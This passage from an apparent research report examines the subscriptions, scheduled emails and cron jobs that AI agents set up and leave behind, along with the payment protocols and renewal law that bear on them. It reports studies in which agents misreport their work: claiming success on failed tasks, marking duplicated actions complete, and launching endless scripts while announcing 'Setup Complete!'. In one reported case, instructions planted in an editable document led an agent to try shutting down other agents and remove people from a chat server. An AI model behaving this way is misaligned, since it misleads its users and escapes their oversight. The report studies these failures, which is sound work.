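Adding up payments gets harder when several companies verify them. An AP2 mandate can allow both a card and a bank account, possibly from different credential providers. If each provider counts only the payments it sees, the agent could spend the full $588 through each of them.

### Subscriptions in the other protocols

AP2 covers authorisation and leaves the checkout to other protocols, such as the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for shopping through agents that Shopify helped to develop. Shopify's *Universal Commerce Protocol* lists subscriptions among the things a merchant can handle with UCP. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* (version of 25 August 2026) is narrower. The merchant signs one checkout, and the customer's mandate contains that whole signed checkout. At completion, the merchant compares the checkout's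 identifier, items and totals with the current session. By default, a checkout expires after six hours.

The extension's main checkout fields include items, totals, currency, policies and links to the merchant's terms, but not a renewal date or recurring price. A merchant could put these details in an item's description or in another extension. If the merchant puts them only in the linked terms, the signed total for the design tool is $0 and the $49 recurring price appears only on a web page. The signature covers the link but not the page's contents, so the merchant can change them later.

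The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) is a rival standard that, according to Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*, Stripe, OpenAI and Meta created. The ACP site lists subscriptions among the kinds of commerce the protocol supports. In an ACP purchase through OpenAI, the merchant's payment processor issues a token, which OpenAI passes to the merchant to complete the payment. OpenAI's specification for these delegated payments restricts how the token can be used. But OpenAI is not the seller, and it expects merchants to handle these payments like any other digital payment. For a subscription, that suggests the merchant's ordinary billing system starts the renewals. An agent can therefore buy a subscription through ACP, but this doesn't imply that the customer's limits apply to every later charge.

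Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps merchants tell approved shopping agents from other bots. Mastercard describes its Verifiable Intent as one record that links the cardholder's identity, their instructions to the agent and the resulting purchase, for use in disputes. The company plans to build it into Agent Pay, its payment service for agents. A draft published through the IETF, an internet standards body, lists Verifiable Intent's payment constraints as payees, amount ranges, budgets, recurrence and a reference to the payment mandate, which largely matches AP2. According to a copy of the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, the agent's final authorisation lasts about five minutes, a much shorter time than the subscription it may start. An authorisation signed at 10:25 on 7 December would expire by about 10:30, two weeks before the first charge.

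EMVCo, a technical body jointly owned by six card networks, published a draft framework for agents' card payments on 1 September 2026. According to the trade publication Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* (2026), the draft identifies recurring purchases as a problem to solve. EMVCo proposes "Intent Services", a common way for payment companies to register what a customer allowed and to check it before, during and after a transaction. Such a register could also hold the running totals that separate verifiers can't access. The draft was open for comment until 30 September and creates no duties for subscription merchants.

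### Does a limit on the agent bind the merchant?

Suppose the owner had used AP2 and signed an open Payment Mandate with a maximum of $0, to allow only free trials. If the agent presented it at sign-up, the check would pass, because the trial costs $0. Two weeks later, on 21 December, the merchant's server would start the $49 charge. The agent would present nothing that day, so there would be no closed mandate to compare with the owner's limit.

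AP2's recurrence constraint limits how often the agent can reuse a mandate to pay, for example "monthly, at most 12 times". The specification has no rule for a renewal that the merchant starts later. Its term "Merchant-initiated charge" means that the merchant starts the card payment for a checkout that the customer or agent has just approved.

The best argument that the mandate does bind the merchant is that the payment processor must verify that the payment credential covers the checkout in question. On a strict reading, a credential for a $0 checkout on 7 December doesn't cover a $49 renewal on 21 December, so the processor should refuse the charge.

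This argument has two weaknesses. A merchant could treat the renewal as part of the original checkout if the terms mentioned it, and AP2 leaves the contents of a checkout to other protocols. The merchant could also have stored the card separately, in which case the renewal would go through the ordinary card system and the processor would have no AP2 mandate to check. The original mandate might even help the merchant in a dispute, as signed evidence that the customer's agent accepted a checkout with renewal terms. The weight of that evidence is a legal question, and AP2 does not cover how disputes are handled.

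The AP2 specification and UCP's mandate rules do not settle whether a customer's limit still applies when a merchant charges for a renewal. ACP's and Mastercard's descriptions of their systems don't establish that it does, either. EMVCo's proposed register could be a place to check the limit, but only if card networks or banks consult it for charges that merchants start as well as those that agents start.

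In an example from Subscription Insider, a customer tells an agent to renew software subscriptions unless the price rises by more than 10%. For the design tool, the limit would be $53.90. How the limit is enforced depends on who starts the payment. If the agent pays each month through a new checkout, it has to present its mandate each time, and a verifier can refuse a $59 charge. Each payment then also depends on the agent's scheduler, so a failed run could let a wanted subscription lapse. If the merchant charges a stored card, the agent can only watch the price and cancel in time. This works if the agent learns of the increase before the cancel-by time and still has access to the merchant's account.

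## Who is bound by a renewal the agent accepted, and who is warned?

The design tool's merchant will charge $49 on 21 December because nobody will have cancelled the trial. US regulators call such a term a "negative option", meaning that the seller treats the customer's silence or failure to act as acceptance. A 2026 notice from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans*, sorts these offers into four types. In a prenotification plan, the seller announces each item, such as a book of the month, and ships it unless the customer declines. In a continuity plan, the seller delivers goods or services until the customer cancels. An automatic renewal extends a subscription that would otherwise expire. The fourth type, which includes the design tool, is a free trial that becomes a paid plan.

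A customer's silence is reasonable evidence of consent to a renewal only if the customer agreed to the arrangement at the start and can still find out about the deadline. An agent can interfere with both conditions.

### The rules on renewals

The main federal law in the United States is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) of 2010. A seller that charges for a negative option online must clearly and conspicuously disclose all material terms before it takes the customer's billing details, get the customer's express informed consent before charging, and offer a simple way to stop the charges. None of these duties includes a reminder, so a seller can comply without warning the customer before a renewal charge.

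In October 2024 the FTC adopted a more detailed rule for all media. It would have required sellers to get consent to the renewal term separately from the rest of the purchase, for example with a tick box, and to show the amount, the deadline and the way to cancel right beside that box. Cancelling would have had to be at least as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck down the rule on 8 July 2025, six days before the last compliance date, because the FTC had skipped a preliminary economic analysis that the law required. That left the FTC with its 1973 rule, which covers only prenotification plans. In 2024 the agency's staff estimated that the 1973 rule applied to 25 sellers.

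The FTC reopened its negative option rulemaking in March 2026 and asked for public comments until 13 April. It reported that complaints about negative options had risen from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025. ZwillGen's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026), a law firm's commentary, estimates that an amended rule is probably years away. Meanwhile, the FTC brings individual cases. Amazon agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement in 2025 over how it enrolled people in Prime, according to AARP's *JustAnswer accused of subscription traps*.

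About 30 states have rules of their own, and New York City added the first municipal one, in force since 1 October 2026. Mondaq's *New York City’s Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026) gives its notice periods:

| Event | When the seller must send notice |
|---|---|
| Renewal for six months or more, after a paid term of at least a year | 15 to 45 days before the cancellation deadline |
| First charge after a trial of more than a month | 3 to 21 days before the cancellation deadline |
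| Price rise or other material change | 5 to 30 days before the change |

New York State also uses the 15-to-45-day window for renewals. Under the city rule, a New Yorker who took the design tool's 14-day trial for private use would get a reminder only if the price rose, because the trial is too short to trigger one and monthly renewals don't either. The rule also requires sellers to offer cancellation through the same channels as enrolment. Read literally, it would require a merchant that lets agents subscribe through a programming interface to let them cancel through it too.

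The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 would help this customer more. It makes traders send a reminder before a free trial turns into a paid plan, and generally at least every six months after that. It also gives customers a 14-day cooling-off period after sign-up, and another after a trial converts or a contract renews for a year or more. The government has postponed these rules from spring 2026 to autumn 2026 at the earliest, so someone who signs up in December 2026 can't assume that they apply.

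EU law imposes no general duty to send renewal reminders. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, an online seller must show the price immediately before the order and label the order button to make clear that ordering means paying. If the label is wrong, the order does not bind the consumer. Customers usually have 14 days to withdraw. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that trial customers get another 14 days once the paid period starts if the seller did not clearly tell them at sign-up that the trial would become a paid plan.

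Most of this law protects consumers, so in the UK and the EU it generally doesn't cover the design tool, which the shop's owner is buying for a business. The US position is less clear. The FTC's list of recent cases includes one against First American Payment Systems, a card processor that served small merchants, but the FTC has also asked whether dealings between sophisticated businesses need the same protection.

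### A term on the page that customers did not agree to

In January 2026, the FTC sued JustAnswer, a website where people ask vets, lawyers and other experts questions. The agency alleges that JustAnswer enrolled customers in a subscription without their informed consent, even though the price was on the payment page.

According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), most customers reached JustAnswer through a search advertisement and met a chatbot called Pearl. The bot took their question, then offered a form "to join JustAnswer for $5 (fully-refundable)". On a desktop computer, that message stayed beside the form while the customer typed a card number. The customer agreed to "a $39 monthly membership fee today and each month until I cancel" in smaller print between the form and a large "Confirm now" button. JustAnswer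 then charged both amounts at once.

The FTC argues that customers were unlikely to notice that small print, and that those who did were unlikely to understand it because it contradicted the $5 offer next to it. Its complaint cites the company's own figures. Between February 2020 and July 2024, customer service staff tagged 679,035 complaints as "unaware of recurring membership". In 2022, about 238,000 customers, more than 8% of active users, disputed a charge with their card company. These are allegations, and complaint counts don't show how many customers did understand the terms, but the figures are still strong evidence that the text failed to inform many people. A law firm's analysis on Mondaq (2026) notes that regulators now look at the placement, prominence and timing of a disclosure as well as its presence.

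Type size and placement matter because people skim. A language model reading a page's text can pick up $39 in small print as easily as in a headline, so an agent might have noticed the fee that so many customers missed. It might equally have taken Pearl's message at face value. Even if it noticed the fee, the person paying would know only if the agent told them.

### When the agent clicks

It helps to separate two questions: whether the agent's click made a contract, and whether the merchant had the consent it needs before charging.

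There is a strong case that the owner is contractually bound by the renewal, at least in the United States. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract does not lose its legal effect solely because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms. The drafters were thinking of systems such as automatic reordering, but their definition of "electronic agent" covers any program that acts without a person reviewing each step.

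Fairness is also a reason to bind the user, because someone who wants merchants to honour an agent's bargains is poorly placed to disown a renewal it accepted. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) defines the right to use an agent on a website as the account holder's revocable and limited authority to have software exercise privileges that the holder already has. On this view the agent has no standing of its own and acts only as the user's representative, though the paper is about when platforms may shut agents out and doesn't discuss renewals. Companies already answer for their own software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), for example, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

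E-SIGN applies if the agent's action is attributable to the user, but it doesn't settle when that is so. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current technical protocols can establish that a system authorised an agent, but not under what legal authority the agent acted or whether anyone validly granted it. The shop's owner gave the agent a card and asked it to launch a newsletter. Whether that included authority to commit to $49 a month depends on the instruction and can't be determined from a login.

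The argument that consent is missing rests on ROSCA's wording, which requires the consumer's express informed consent before the charge. Contract law routinely binds people to terms they never read, so a valid contract doesn't prove that the charge was lawful. JD Supra's *When AI Clicks “Pay”* makes the related point that payment law assumes a human decision at the time of each transaction.

A person can consent in advance, though. An owner who writes "subscribe to a design tool for up to $50 a month and keep it until I say stop" has given informed consent before the agent starts. An owner who writes "find me a free tool" has not agreed to pay for anything. The owner in the newsletter case falls between the two, having asked for a launch and left the choice of tools to the agent. The contract probably stands, but there is little evidence that the owner gave informed consent to $49 a month.

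Suppose the merchant displayed the price in large type, but the agent left it out of its final report. The user is as uninformed as JustAnswer's customers allegedly were, but the merchant has misled nobody. The merchant could also argue that agency law generally attributes an agent's knowledge to the person it acts for, although no settled rule extends this to software. ROSCA fits this situation badly because its duties fall on sellers, and here the agent failed to pass the information to its user.

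### Disputed charges and what regulators have said

Many such disputes will go to a bank before they reach a court. PYMNTS, a payments news outlet, says the customer will likely call the agent's purchase unauthorised and the bank will call it valid. US rules for personal accounts depend on whether the person who made the payment had authority. If a consumer lends a debit card to a relative who then overspends, the consumer bears the loss until they tell the bank that the relative may no longer use the card. Whether an AI agent counts as such a person is unsettled. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), an overview from a company that sells payment-dispute software, found no guidance on this from the US consumer finance regulator as of November 2026.

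Visa's position is clearer. Its rules of 24 October 2026, as Chargeflow reports them, make the cardholder responsible for any action taken by an "Agentic Payment Provider". For repeated purchases, the cardholder's consent lasts until they change or cancel it or it expires. The rules create no new dispute procedure. They are written for agent platforms that hold Visa credentials, so they may not cover an agent that typed a card number into a web form, as the shop's agent did.

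Regulators have said little specifically about agents and subscriptions. According to Chargeflow, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September 2026 that it was too early for new laws on AI agents, and warned companies against using agents to escape blame. In its March notice, the FTC asked whether third parties enrol customers in subscriptions and how that affects informed consent, but its examples were payment and subscription-management companies. The UK Treasury consulted on whether its rules on payment consent and liability need to change for agents, and had not published a response by 16 November.

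The European Commission has gone furthest, with a proposal of 11 November 2026 for a Digital Fairness Act. Chargeflow's summary of Article 26 describes three settings for an agent that concludes contracts: the consumer confirms every contract, only some (such as those above a set price), or none. The agent would have to show the key terms before the consumer confirms. Consumers would keep their rights even under the last setting. The Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on a text, which would apply only a year after it enters into force.

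The proposal would fill part of the gap that ROSCA leaves, because it places duties on the agent's provider. But if the consumer has asked to confirm only contracts above a set price, the agent could still accept a free trial without confirmation, as it could under a payment mandate, unless the provider counts the later $49 charge toward the price.

### Reminders that no person reads

Suppose the agent filled in the merchant's sign-up form with the address of a mailbox it had created for the task, so that it could click the confirmation link itself. The merchant then sends everything to that mailbox, including the welcome message with the price and the deadline, any reminder, and later notices of price rises or failed payments. Nobody reads these messages because the agent's session is over.

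Suppose the merchant then raises the price to $59, effective 21 March 2027. If the New York City rule applied, the merchant would have to send notice between 19 February and 16 March. It sends the notice on 1 March, but the message goes to the agent's mailbox, and the merchant treats the lack of a reply as acceptance. The merchant has complied with the rule, yet no person has had a chance to object.

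The law on electronic messages mostly favours the merchant here. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act's default rule, a message counts as received once it enters a system that the recipient has designated or uses for such messages, even if no individual is aware of it. The recipient must be able to retrieve the message, so an owner without the password could argue that it was never received. The merchant would reply that the agent chose the address on the owner's behalf and could open the mailbox. That reply again depends on whether the agent's acts count as the owner's.

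The merchant usually can't tell an agent's mailbox from a person's. If it knows it is dealing with an agent, for instance because the agent identifies itself with a signature, there is a reasonable argument that it should also ask for a human contact, but none of the US rules described here requires that. Article 26, as Chargeflow describes it, covers what consumers see before a contract, so later reminders would still go wherever the agent directed them.

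Sending notices to the owner's own address is safer, but the owner may still miss them. Many people now let an agent sort their inbox, and a renewal reminder looks much like marketing. An agent told to archive newsletters and routine notices may file the reminder away without mentioning it. Some merchants post notices only inside the customer's account, behind a login that the owner may never have seen. Visa's rules call for an order confirmation that stays available for at least 120 days, but somebody has to know to look for it.

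An agent can prevent much of this at sign-up by entering an address that a person reads and telling that person which one it used. The record of the pending charge should also include that address. If no one reads messages sent there, the first message to reach the owner will probably be the card statement, which arrives after the $49 has been charged. On a personal US debit account, the customer has 60 days from that statement to report an unauthorised transfer, and may lose protection for later transfers by missing that deadline.

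## What has happened when agents left timed or repeating work behind?

There is little evidence on what timed or repeating work agents leave behind. In one laboratory study, researchers watched agents start work that had no end. A scan of source code found agent programs that could repeat without limit, and several benchmarks test related skills, such as noticing hidden terms or acting at a set time. None of this shows how often agents leave such work behind for ordinary users.

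### Endless work in a two-week study

The laboratory study is *Agents of Chaos*, in which Shapira and colleagues gave six OpenClaw agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and access to a Discord chat server. The agents also had unrestricted use of the command line, which goes beyond OpenClaw's default settings. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, but many of the tests came from other people. In the fourth case, a person who was not the owner tried four times to draw agents named Ash and Flux into endless work:

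1. The person asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash checked at lengthening intervals for about three minutes, found the files stable and stopped.
2. The person asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and then monitor that same file, so that checking would itself cause changes. Ash started two background scripts, one to write and one to watch, and announced "Setup Complete!" Both scripts were endless loops.
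3. The person asked Ash to compare notes with Flux. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code. The exchange ended after about six minutes.
4. The person told both agents to answer each other's messages with a thought and a follow-up question. They did so, and Flux also created a cron job, with no end date, to look for new messages from Ash.

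The second attempt comes closest to the shop's weekday report, because a request made in a chat became a permanent process on the owner's server and the agent's announcement was as accurate as "task completed". When the person asked what would happen with ten files instead of one, Ash listed wasted resources, conflicts between the scripts and the difficulty of stopping them later. But it left the two scripts running and offered to build a larger version. Because the scripts weren't scheduled jobs, neither OpenClaw's list of automations nor the server's cron table would have shown them.

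The team has published two accounts of how long the fourth attempt lasted. In their February 2026 preprint, Shapira and colleagues wrote that it lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the chunks of text that models process), and that the owner intervened. On the study's website, they wrote that it lasted about one hour on 8 February, after which the agents removed their own relay cron jobs. The shorter figure is probably right, because the team checked the website's text against the agents' session logs. According to the website, the study ended on 17 February, nine days after 8 February, so the team may have counted up to the end of the study in the preprint without establishing when the messages stopped. If so, the researchers lost track of whether a repeating job was still running.

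Before the planned test, two agents seemed to be answering each other in an endless loop, and their owner panicked and took Flux down. It later emerged that a person had been stepping in every few messages to prompt the agents to continue.

Owners' instructions also caused trouble. One owner told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate. The agent repeatedly replied to messages it had already answered, because the instruction had no stopping condition. The team first had the agent devise its own way to track replies, then, after several days of changes, limited it to unread messages. In another case, a researcher asked the agents Doug and Mira to remember all their conversations with her. Each created a file that grew with every later exchange, a recurring effect triggered by new messages rather than by a schedule.

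In one case, a user persuaded the agent Ash to help write a "constitution" for the agents and store it on GitHub, where the user could still edit it. Anyone who read the document that day would have found nothing wrong, but the user later added instructions for invented holidays, and Ash followed them. It tried to shut down other agents and removed people from the chat server.

### How far the study carries

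Shapira and colleagues looked for single counterexamples, which show that a failure can happen but not how often. They observed that people started most of the agents' actions, and that the agents rarely created cron jobs unless their owner told them to. An ordinary user may therefore be at less risk from an agent scheduling work on its own initiative than from an agent turning an open-ended request into a permanent process.

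OpenClaw's maintainers, including Peter Steinberger, object to the study's set-up. They say that they built OpenClaw as a personal assistant for one user, and that the researchers put it in a group chat with hostile strangers. They also object that the study does not compare OpenClaw with similar systems. Shapira and colleagues concede that their set-up did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations.

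The objection is strong for the cases in which outsiders gave the orders, including the endless scripts, which OpenClaw's default limits might also have prevented. It is much weaker for the repeated email replies, because there the owner gave their own agent an ordinary instruction, which is the use the maintainers have in mind. The complaint about comparisons is fair, because the study can't show whether another framework would have done better.

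### Loops in published agent programs

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched 6,549 code repositories for what they call infinite agentic loops, in which an agent program can keep calling a model or a tool without an effective limit. Their software translates each project's code into a common list of model calls, tool calls, loops and limits, so that it can analyze different agent frameworks in the same way. It then connects these into a graph to find cycles, in which steps can lead back to themselves. It flags any cycle that repeats costly actions or keeps accumulating data, unless a limit covers the entire cycle.

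The software flagged 74 cases, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand. The confirmed cases came from 47 projects, fewer than 1% of the repositories, but checking the flagged cases doesn't show how many the software missed.

One confirmed case is in Bisheng, an open-source project. Its code calls a model, and whenever the model returns a web search request, the code adds the exchange to the conversation and calls the model again. Each call costs more than the last because the conversation is longer. The loop ends when the model returns no search request, but the code has no limit on rounds or time. Most runs presumably end quickly, which would make the missing limits easy to overlook.

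A loop of this kind keeps a session from ending, whereas the shop's cron job keeps running after a session that ended normally. In both cases, nothing outside the repeating work forces it to stop. Common frameworks offer a maximum number of rounds, but developers can leave it out, misuse it or attach it to the wrong part of the program. Hou and colleagues cite blog posts and user reports of such loops in real deployments, but their own count covers only code that could loop indefinitely. Neither they nor Shapira and colleagues measured how often agents leave a paid trial or a rented server running.

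### Do agents notice hidden terms?

A trial's renewal can surprise the user when the agent misses the renewal terms or doesn't pass them on. Tests of "dark patterns", interface designs that steer people into choices they may not want, are relevant to the risk of missing the terms. *SusBench* (2025) tested five computer-use agents, which operate websites through the same interface as a person, on 313 tasks across 55 real websites. The researchers inserted nine types of deceptive features into the live pages and also tested human participants.

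Agents and people did about equally well. Both avoided fake social proof, forced actions, misleadingly prominent buttons and wording that shames people for declining, each more than 85% of the time. Both succeeded less than half the time against preselected options, trick wording and hidden information.

The second group matters most for free trials, where a pre-ticked box for a yearly plan is a preselected option and a monthly price in small print is a form of hidden information. The *SusBench* result suggests that agents often fail to act on either, but those agents date from 2025 and later ones may do better.

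Dark patterns are common. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) reports that the FTC and international consumer protection networks found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the websites and apps they examined in 2024, and several on 67%.

However, an agent that understood the $49 charge could still leave it out of its closing message, so avoiding a trap doesn't show that an agent would report the term. A direct test would give agents sign-up tasks with renewal terms and check whether their final reports included the price, the date and the place to cancel.

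### Acting at the right time

Some requests require the agent itself to act later. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, such as email, calendar and shopping. One of its timed tasks asks the agent to message the colleagues the user is due to meet that day and ask them who should order the cab. If nobody answers within three minutes, the agent must order it. *ARE* (2025), the first report on the platform, explains that agents have to start timed actions on their own, not just set an alert.

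The simulated clock keeps running while the model generates text, so an agent that reasons for too long can miss its deadline. A program compares every change the agent made with a list of expected changes and accepts small differences in timing. On 450 runs that people had labelled, the program agreed with the labels 98% of the time, while a language model acting as judge agreed 72% of the time.

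GPT-5, set to a high level of reasoning, came first on Gaia2 by solving 42% of all tasks at the first attempt, but it failed on the time-sensitive ones, probably because long reasoning used up the time in which it should have acted. That model dates from August 2025, so its failure is weak evidence about current agents. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) later used Gaia2 and two other benchmarks to test a design in which helper agents can ask for new instructions halfway through a task. The design raised success by an average of 9.1% relative to the best alternative, but that average covers all three benchmarks, so it doesn't show whether timing improved.

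Gaia2's timed tasks also differ from the shop's case because the agent is still working when the three minutes run out, so it can check its messages and react. Thursday's newsletter goes out long after the session has ended, and a high score on Gaia2 would not show that an agent had told its user it was scheduled.

### What agents report when the outcome is unclear

Sometimes an agent cannot tell whether an action has taken effect. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, created 3,678 versions of everyday app tasks and added up to four hazards to each. The hazards were an error message that didn't show whether a change had gone through, a third person contradicting the user, planted instructions, and a prompt to make changes in an unrelated app. With all four present, the average success rate of 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. Claude Fable 5.1,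 one of the strongest, fell from 96.6% to 56.0%.

The share of runs in which an agent overclaimed, by reporting success on an unfinished task or claiming an action it never took, rose from 27.4% to 61.4%. In both conditions, the overclaiming rate was about nine-tenths of the failure rate. The agents seem to have claimed success after most failures in both conditions, so the increase may come from the additional failures the hazards caused rather than from agents becoming less honest under pressure.

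Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live*, looked more closely at a single kind of uncertainty. An agent asks a service to charge a card or send an email, the connection times out, and the agent has to decide whether to try again. Li built a simulation of six services, covering billing, email, social media, support tickets, databases and software deployment. He injected twelve kinds of fault and kept a hidden ledger of everything that actually happened. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, went through the simulation in September 2026, for a total of 25,930 runs across all experiments. The six strongest models duplicated actions at very different rates, depending on the fault:

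| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| It ran, but the reply got lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| It ran, but the server reported an error | Server error | 8% |
| It ran 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% |
| It ran twice | Success | 74% |

The strong models usually checked whether an action had already happened before retrying it. This check finds an action whose reply was lost, but it misses one whose request is delayed, because that action has not happened yet. In this report's terms, the delayed request is a pending effect that nobody set up on purpose.

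Li proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem. Suppose a request times out at time *t*. It may never run, or it may run at *t* + *δ* and appear in the service's listings only after a further lag *λ*. An agent that always completes the task in the first case must resend the request by some time *t* + *T*. If *δ* is greater than *T* + *λ*, the agent sees the same information in both cases until then, so it also resends in the second case and the action happens twice. Waiting helps only if the service guarantees a maximum delay. When Li let requests arrive up to two hours late, waiting an hour before checking still left duplicates in 16% of runs.

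An unreliable check led to more duplicates than no check at all. When a service offered no way to look up past actions, the strong models asked a human operator in 87% of the runs in which a request had gone through despite the fault, and duplicates occurred in 13%. When they could look up past actions but the listing lagged behind, they trusted it and duplicated in 31%. Similarly, when software was supposed to verify before any retry, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator less often, and its duplicates from late requests rose from 50% to 71%.

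At the end of each run, the agent had to fill in a report with a status and a list of actions whose outcomes it was unsure of. In Li's main experiment, 1,279 runs contained at least one duplicate. The agent marked 90% of them as completed, and in 80% it also left the list of uncertain actions empty. A person reading those reports would have had no reason to look for a second charge or email.

Some of these empty lists are excusable, because the 90% figure includes cases where a service ran a request twice and returned an ordinary success message, so the agent had no sign that anything had gone wrong. But a timeout is a sign of trouble, and an agent that saw one could have listed the action as uncertain even if it believed its second attempt had fixed the problem.

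The services were simulated, with faults added on purpose, so the figures don't show how often duplicates occur in normal use. Li's instructions also ended with a request to do everything exactly once, which few shop owners would think to include. When he removed that sentence for six of the models, duplicates from late requests rose from 58% to 71%. The most effective change was to have the services accept an idempotency key, a label that lets them recognise a repeated request, for every action that could be duplicated. With that change, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%.

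The shop's newsletter could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the agent asks the mail provider at 10:20 to schedule the email, and the request times out. At 10:21 the agent finds no scheduled email and sends the request again. At 10:22 the first request reaches the provider, which then has two identical emails to 1,200 customers scheduled for Thursday at 09:00. The agent reports at 10:40 that the task is complete. If the emails had gone out immediately, nobody could have recalled the second one. As it is, the owner has almost three days to delete one, but has to look at the provider's own list to find the duplicate.

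## Why do ordinary logs miss effects that have not happened yet?

At 10:40 on Monday the shop's owner has more evidence than the words "task completed". The agent's software has probably logged every tool call, the owner can compare the server's files with a copy from before the session, and the holders have replied to the agent's instructions. Most facts about the five pending effects are somewhere in this material, but no single record lists them, and the $49 price may be missing.

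### What each record holds at 10:40

The log of tool calls is the most detailed. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for logging what software does, defines fields for a call's identifier, the arguments the model passed to the tool, and the result if the call succeeded. For the newsletter, the arguments contain the text, the recipients and the send time, and the result is probably an identifier with a status such as "scheduled". The log includes the send time, Thursday at 09:00, but only as one argument among others, under whatever name the mail provider gives it.

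The other entries are less helpful. The weekday report appears as a shell command containing `0 6 * * 1-5`, from which a reader has to work out the dates. The design tool entry is even harder to interpret. The agent signed up in a browser, so the log contains clicks and typed text ending in a welcome page. It includes the $49 only if it also keeps the text of the pages the agent read.

If the agent had written one script to set everything up, the log would contain even less. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, point out that an agent's own log has a single entry for each action, whatever that action sets off. In one of their runs, the agent ran a short piece of code to look up seven titles in Crossref, a database of academic publications. The agent's log has one entry for this, but operating system monitoring recorded 35 connections to Crossref. A script called `setup_launch.sh`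 would likewise be one line in the shop's log, with an exit code of 0 to mark success and no trace of the five pending effects.

A before-and-after comparison of the server's files is the best of these records for the weekday report, because it shows the new line in the cron table exactly as cron will read it. It misses the other four effects, which are stored on other companies' computers. Many comparisons also cover only part of the machine, and one limited to a project folder would miss the cron table, which Linux keeps in a system directory. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's snapshots, which let users undo its edits, leave out changes made by shell commands, the usual way to edit a cron table.

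Each holder's reply shows that the instruction arrived. The mail provider and the social network return identifiers, the bank returns a reference number, and the merchant shows a welcome page. An identifier helps the owner find or cancel the item later. But a reply describes the holder's state only at the moment it was sent, so the copy in the log stays the same if somebody edits the email on Tuesday.

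### A successful call looks like a finished action

In a log, "schedule email: success" looks the same as "read file: success", though the reading is over and the email is three days away. The cause is that logs describe calls. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and sorted the contents of agent logs into five kinds of information:

- context, such as which agent acted and in which workflow;
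- inputs and results;
- measurements, such as time stamps, token use and cost;
- the agent's stated reasoning;
- the permissions behind an action.

Ordinary log entries don't include a due date. The newsletter's entry is time-stamped Monday morning, when the call took place. Wang and colleagues conclude that a detailed log is not necessarily sufficient evidence. They discuss other gaps, such as missing reasoning, permissions and links between agents, but a missing due date can also make a log insufficient.

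*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that do delegated office, coding and research work, uses four terms that are more exact than "success". An action is attempted once the agent issues it and accepted when the interface acknowledges it. Its effect is committed when the target's state reflects it, and verified when somebody has also checked it against the relevant requirement. An accepted action can still fail to take effect, so the survey recommends keeping an uncertain effect open until the agent inspects the target.

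A log may not show that a request was accepted, even when its effect is already set to happen. In the duplicate newsletter case, the agent's first request timed out, so the log contains an attempt without an acknowledgement, but the provider had scheduled the email.

This scale applies twice to a pending effect, once to setting it up and once to carrying it out. At 10:40, the log proves only that the holders accepted all five instructions, unless the agent also went back and checked. None of the effects has been attempted yet.

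| Pending effect | Evidence that the holder accepted the instruction | Evidence that the arming is committed |
|---|---|---|
| Email to customers | Identifier from the mail provider | The message is in the provider's list of scheduled emails |
| Social media post | Identifier from the network | The post is in the network's list of scheduled posts |
| Weekday report | The command ended without an error | The line is in the server's cron table |
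| Subscription at $49 a month | Welcome page for the trial | The merchant's account page shows the renewal |
| Standing order for $300 | Reference number from the bank | The order is in the bank's list |

To check the scheduled email, the agent would compare the stored text, recipients and send time with the owner's request, which could catch a wrong price before the email goes out. But if the owner asked only for a working design tool, the trial sign-up passes the check, because nobody stated a requirement about what happens on 21 December.

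*LedgerAgent* (2026), a method for agents that handle tasks like refunds and reservations, keeps a ledger of the state of outside systems and updates it only from calls that read that state. After successfully changing a record, the agent has to read it back before the ledger reflects the change. In the newsletter example, the ledger would then contain the scheduled email and its send time as the mail provider has them. This works only if the service holding the pending item offers a tool for reading it and the developer has given the ledger a place to store it. A merchant that shows the renewal only on a web page would probably not meet the first condition.

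Some developers use "committed" more loosely. In *Cordon* (2026), which treats agents' actions as transactions, an external effect commits when it goes out to a service, a user or a network address. By that definition the newsletter was committed on Monday morning, before any customer received it. The definition suits a program that has to decide whether to let a request out, since the program can't control the request afterwards. In a record for the shop's owner, though, "committed" would wrongly suggest that it is too late to stop the email.

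### A later run that nothing links to the agent

Logs usually link each event to its parent, so a process is linked to the tool call that started it, and the call to its session. When the report first runs, at 06:00 on Tuesday, cron starts it, so it has no parent in the agent's log. The server's system log may show that cron ran a command, but it contains no reference to an agent.

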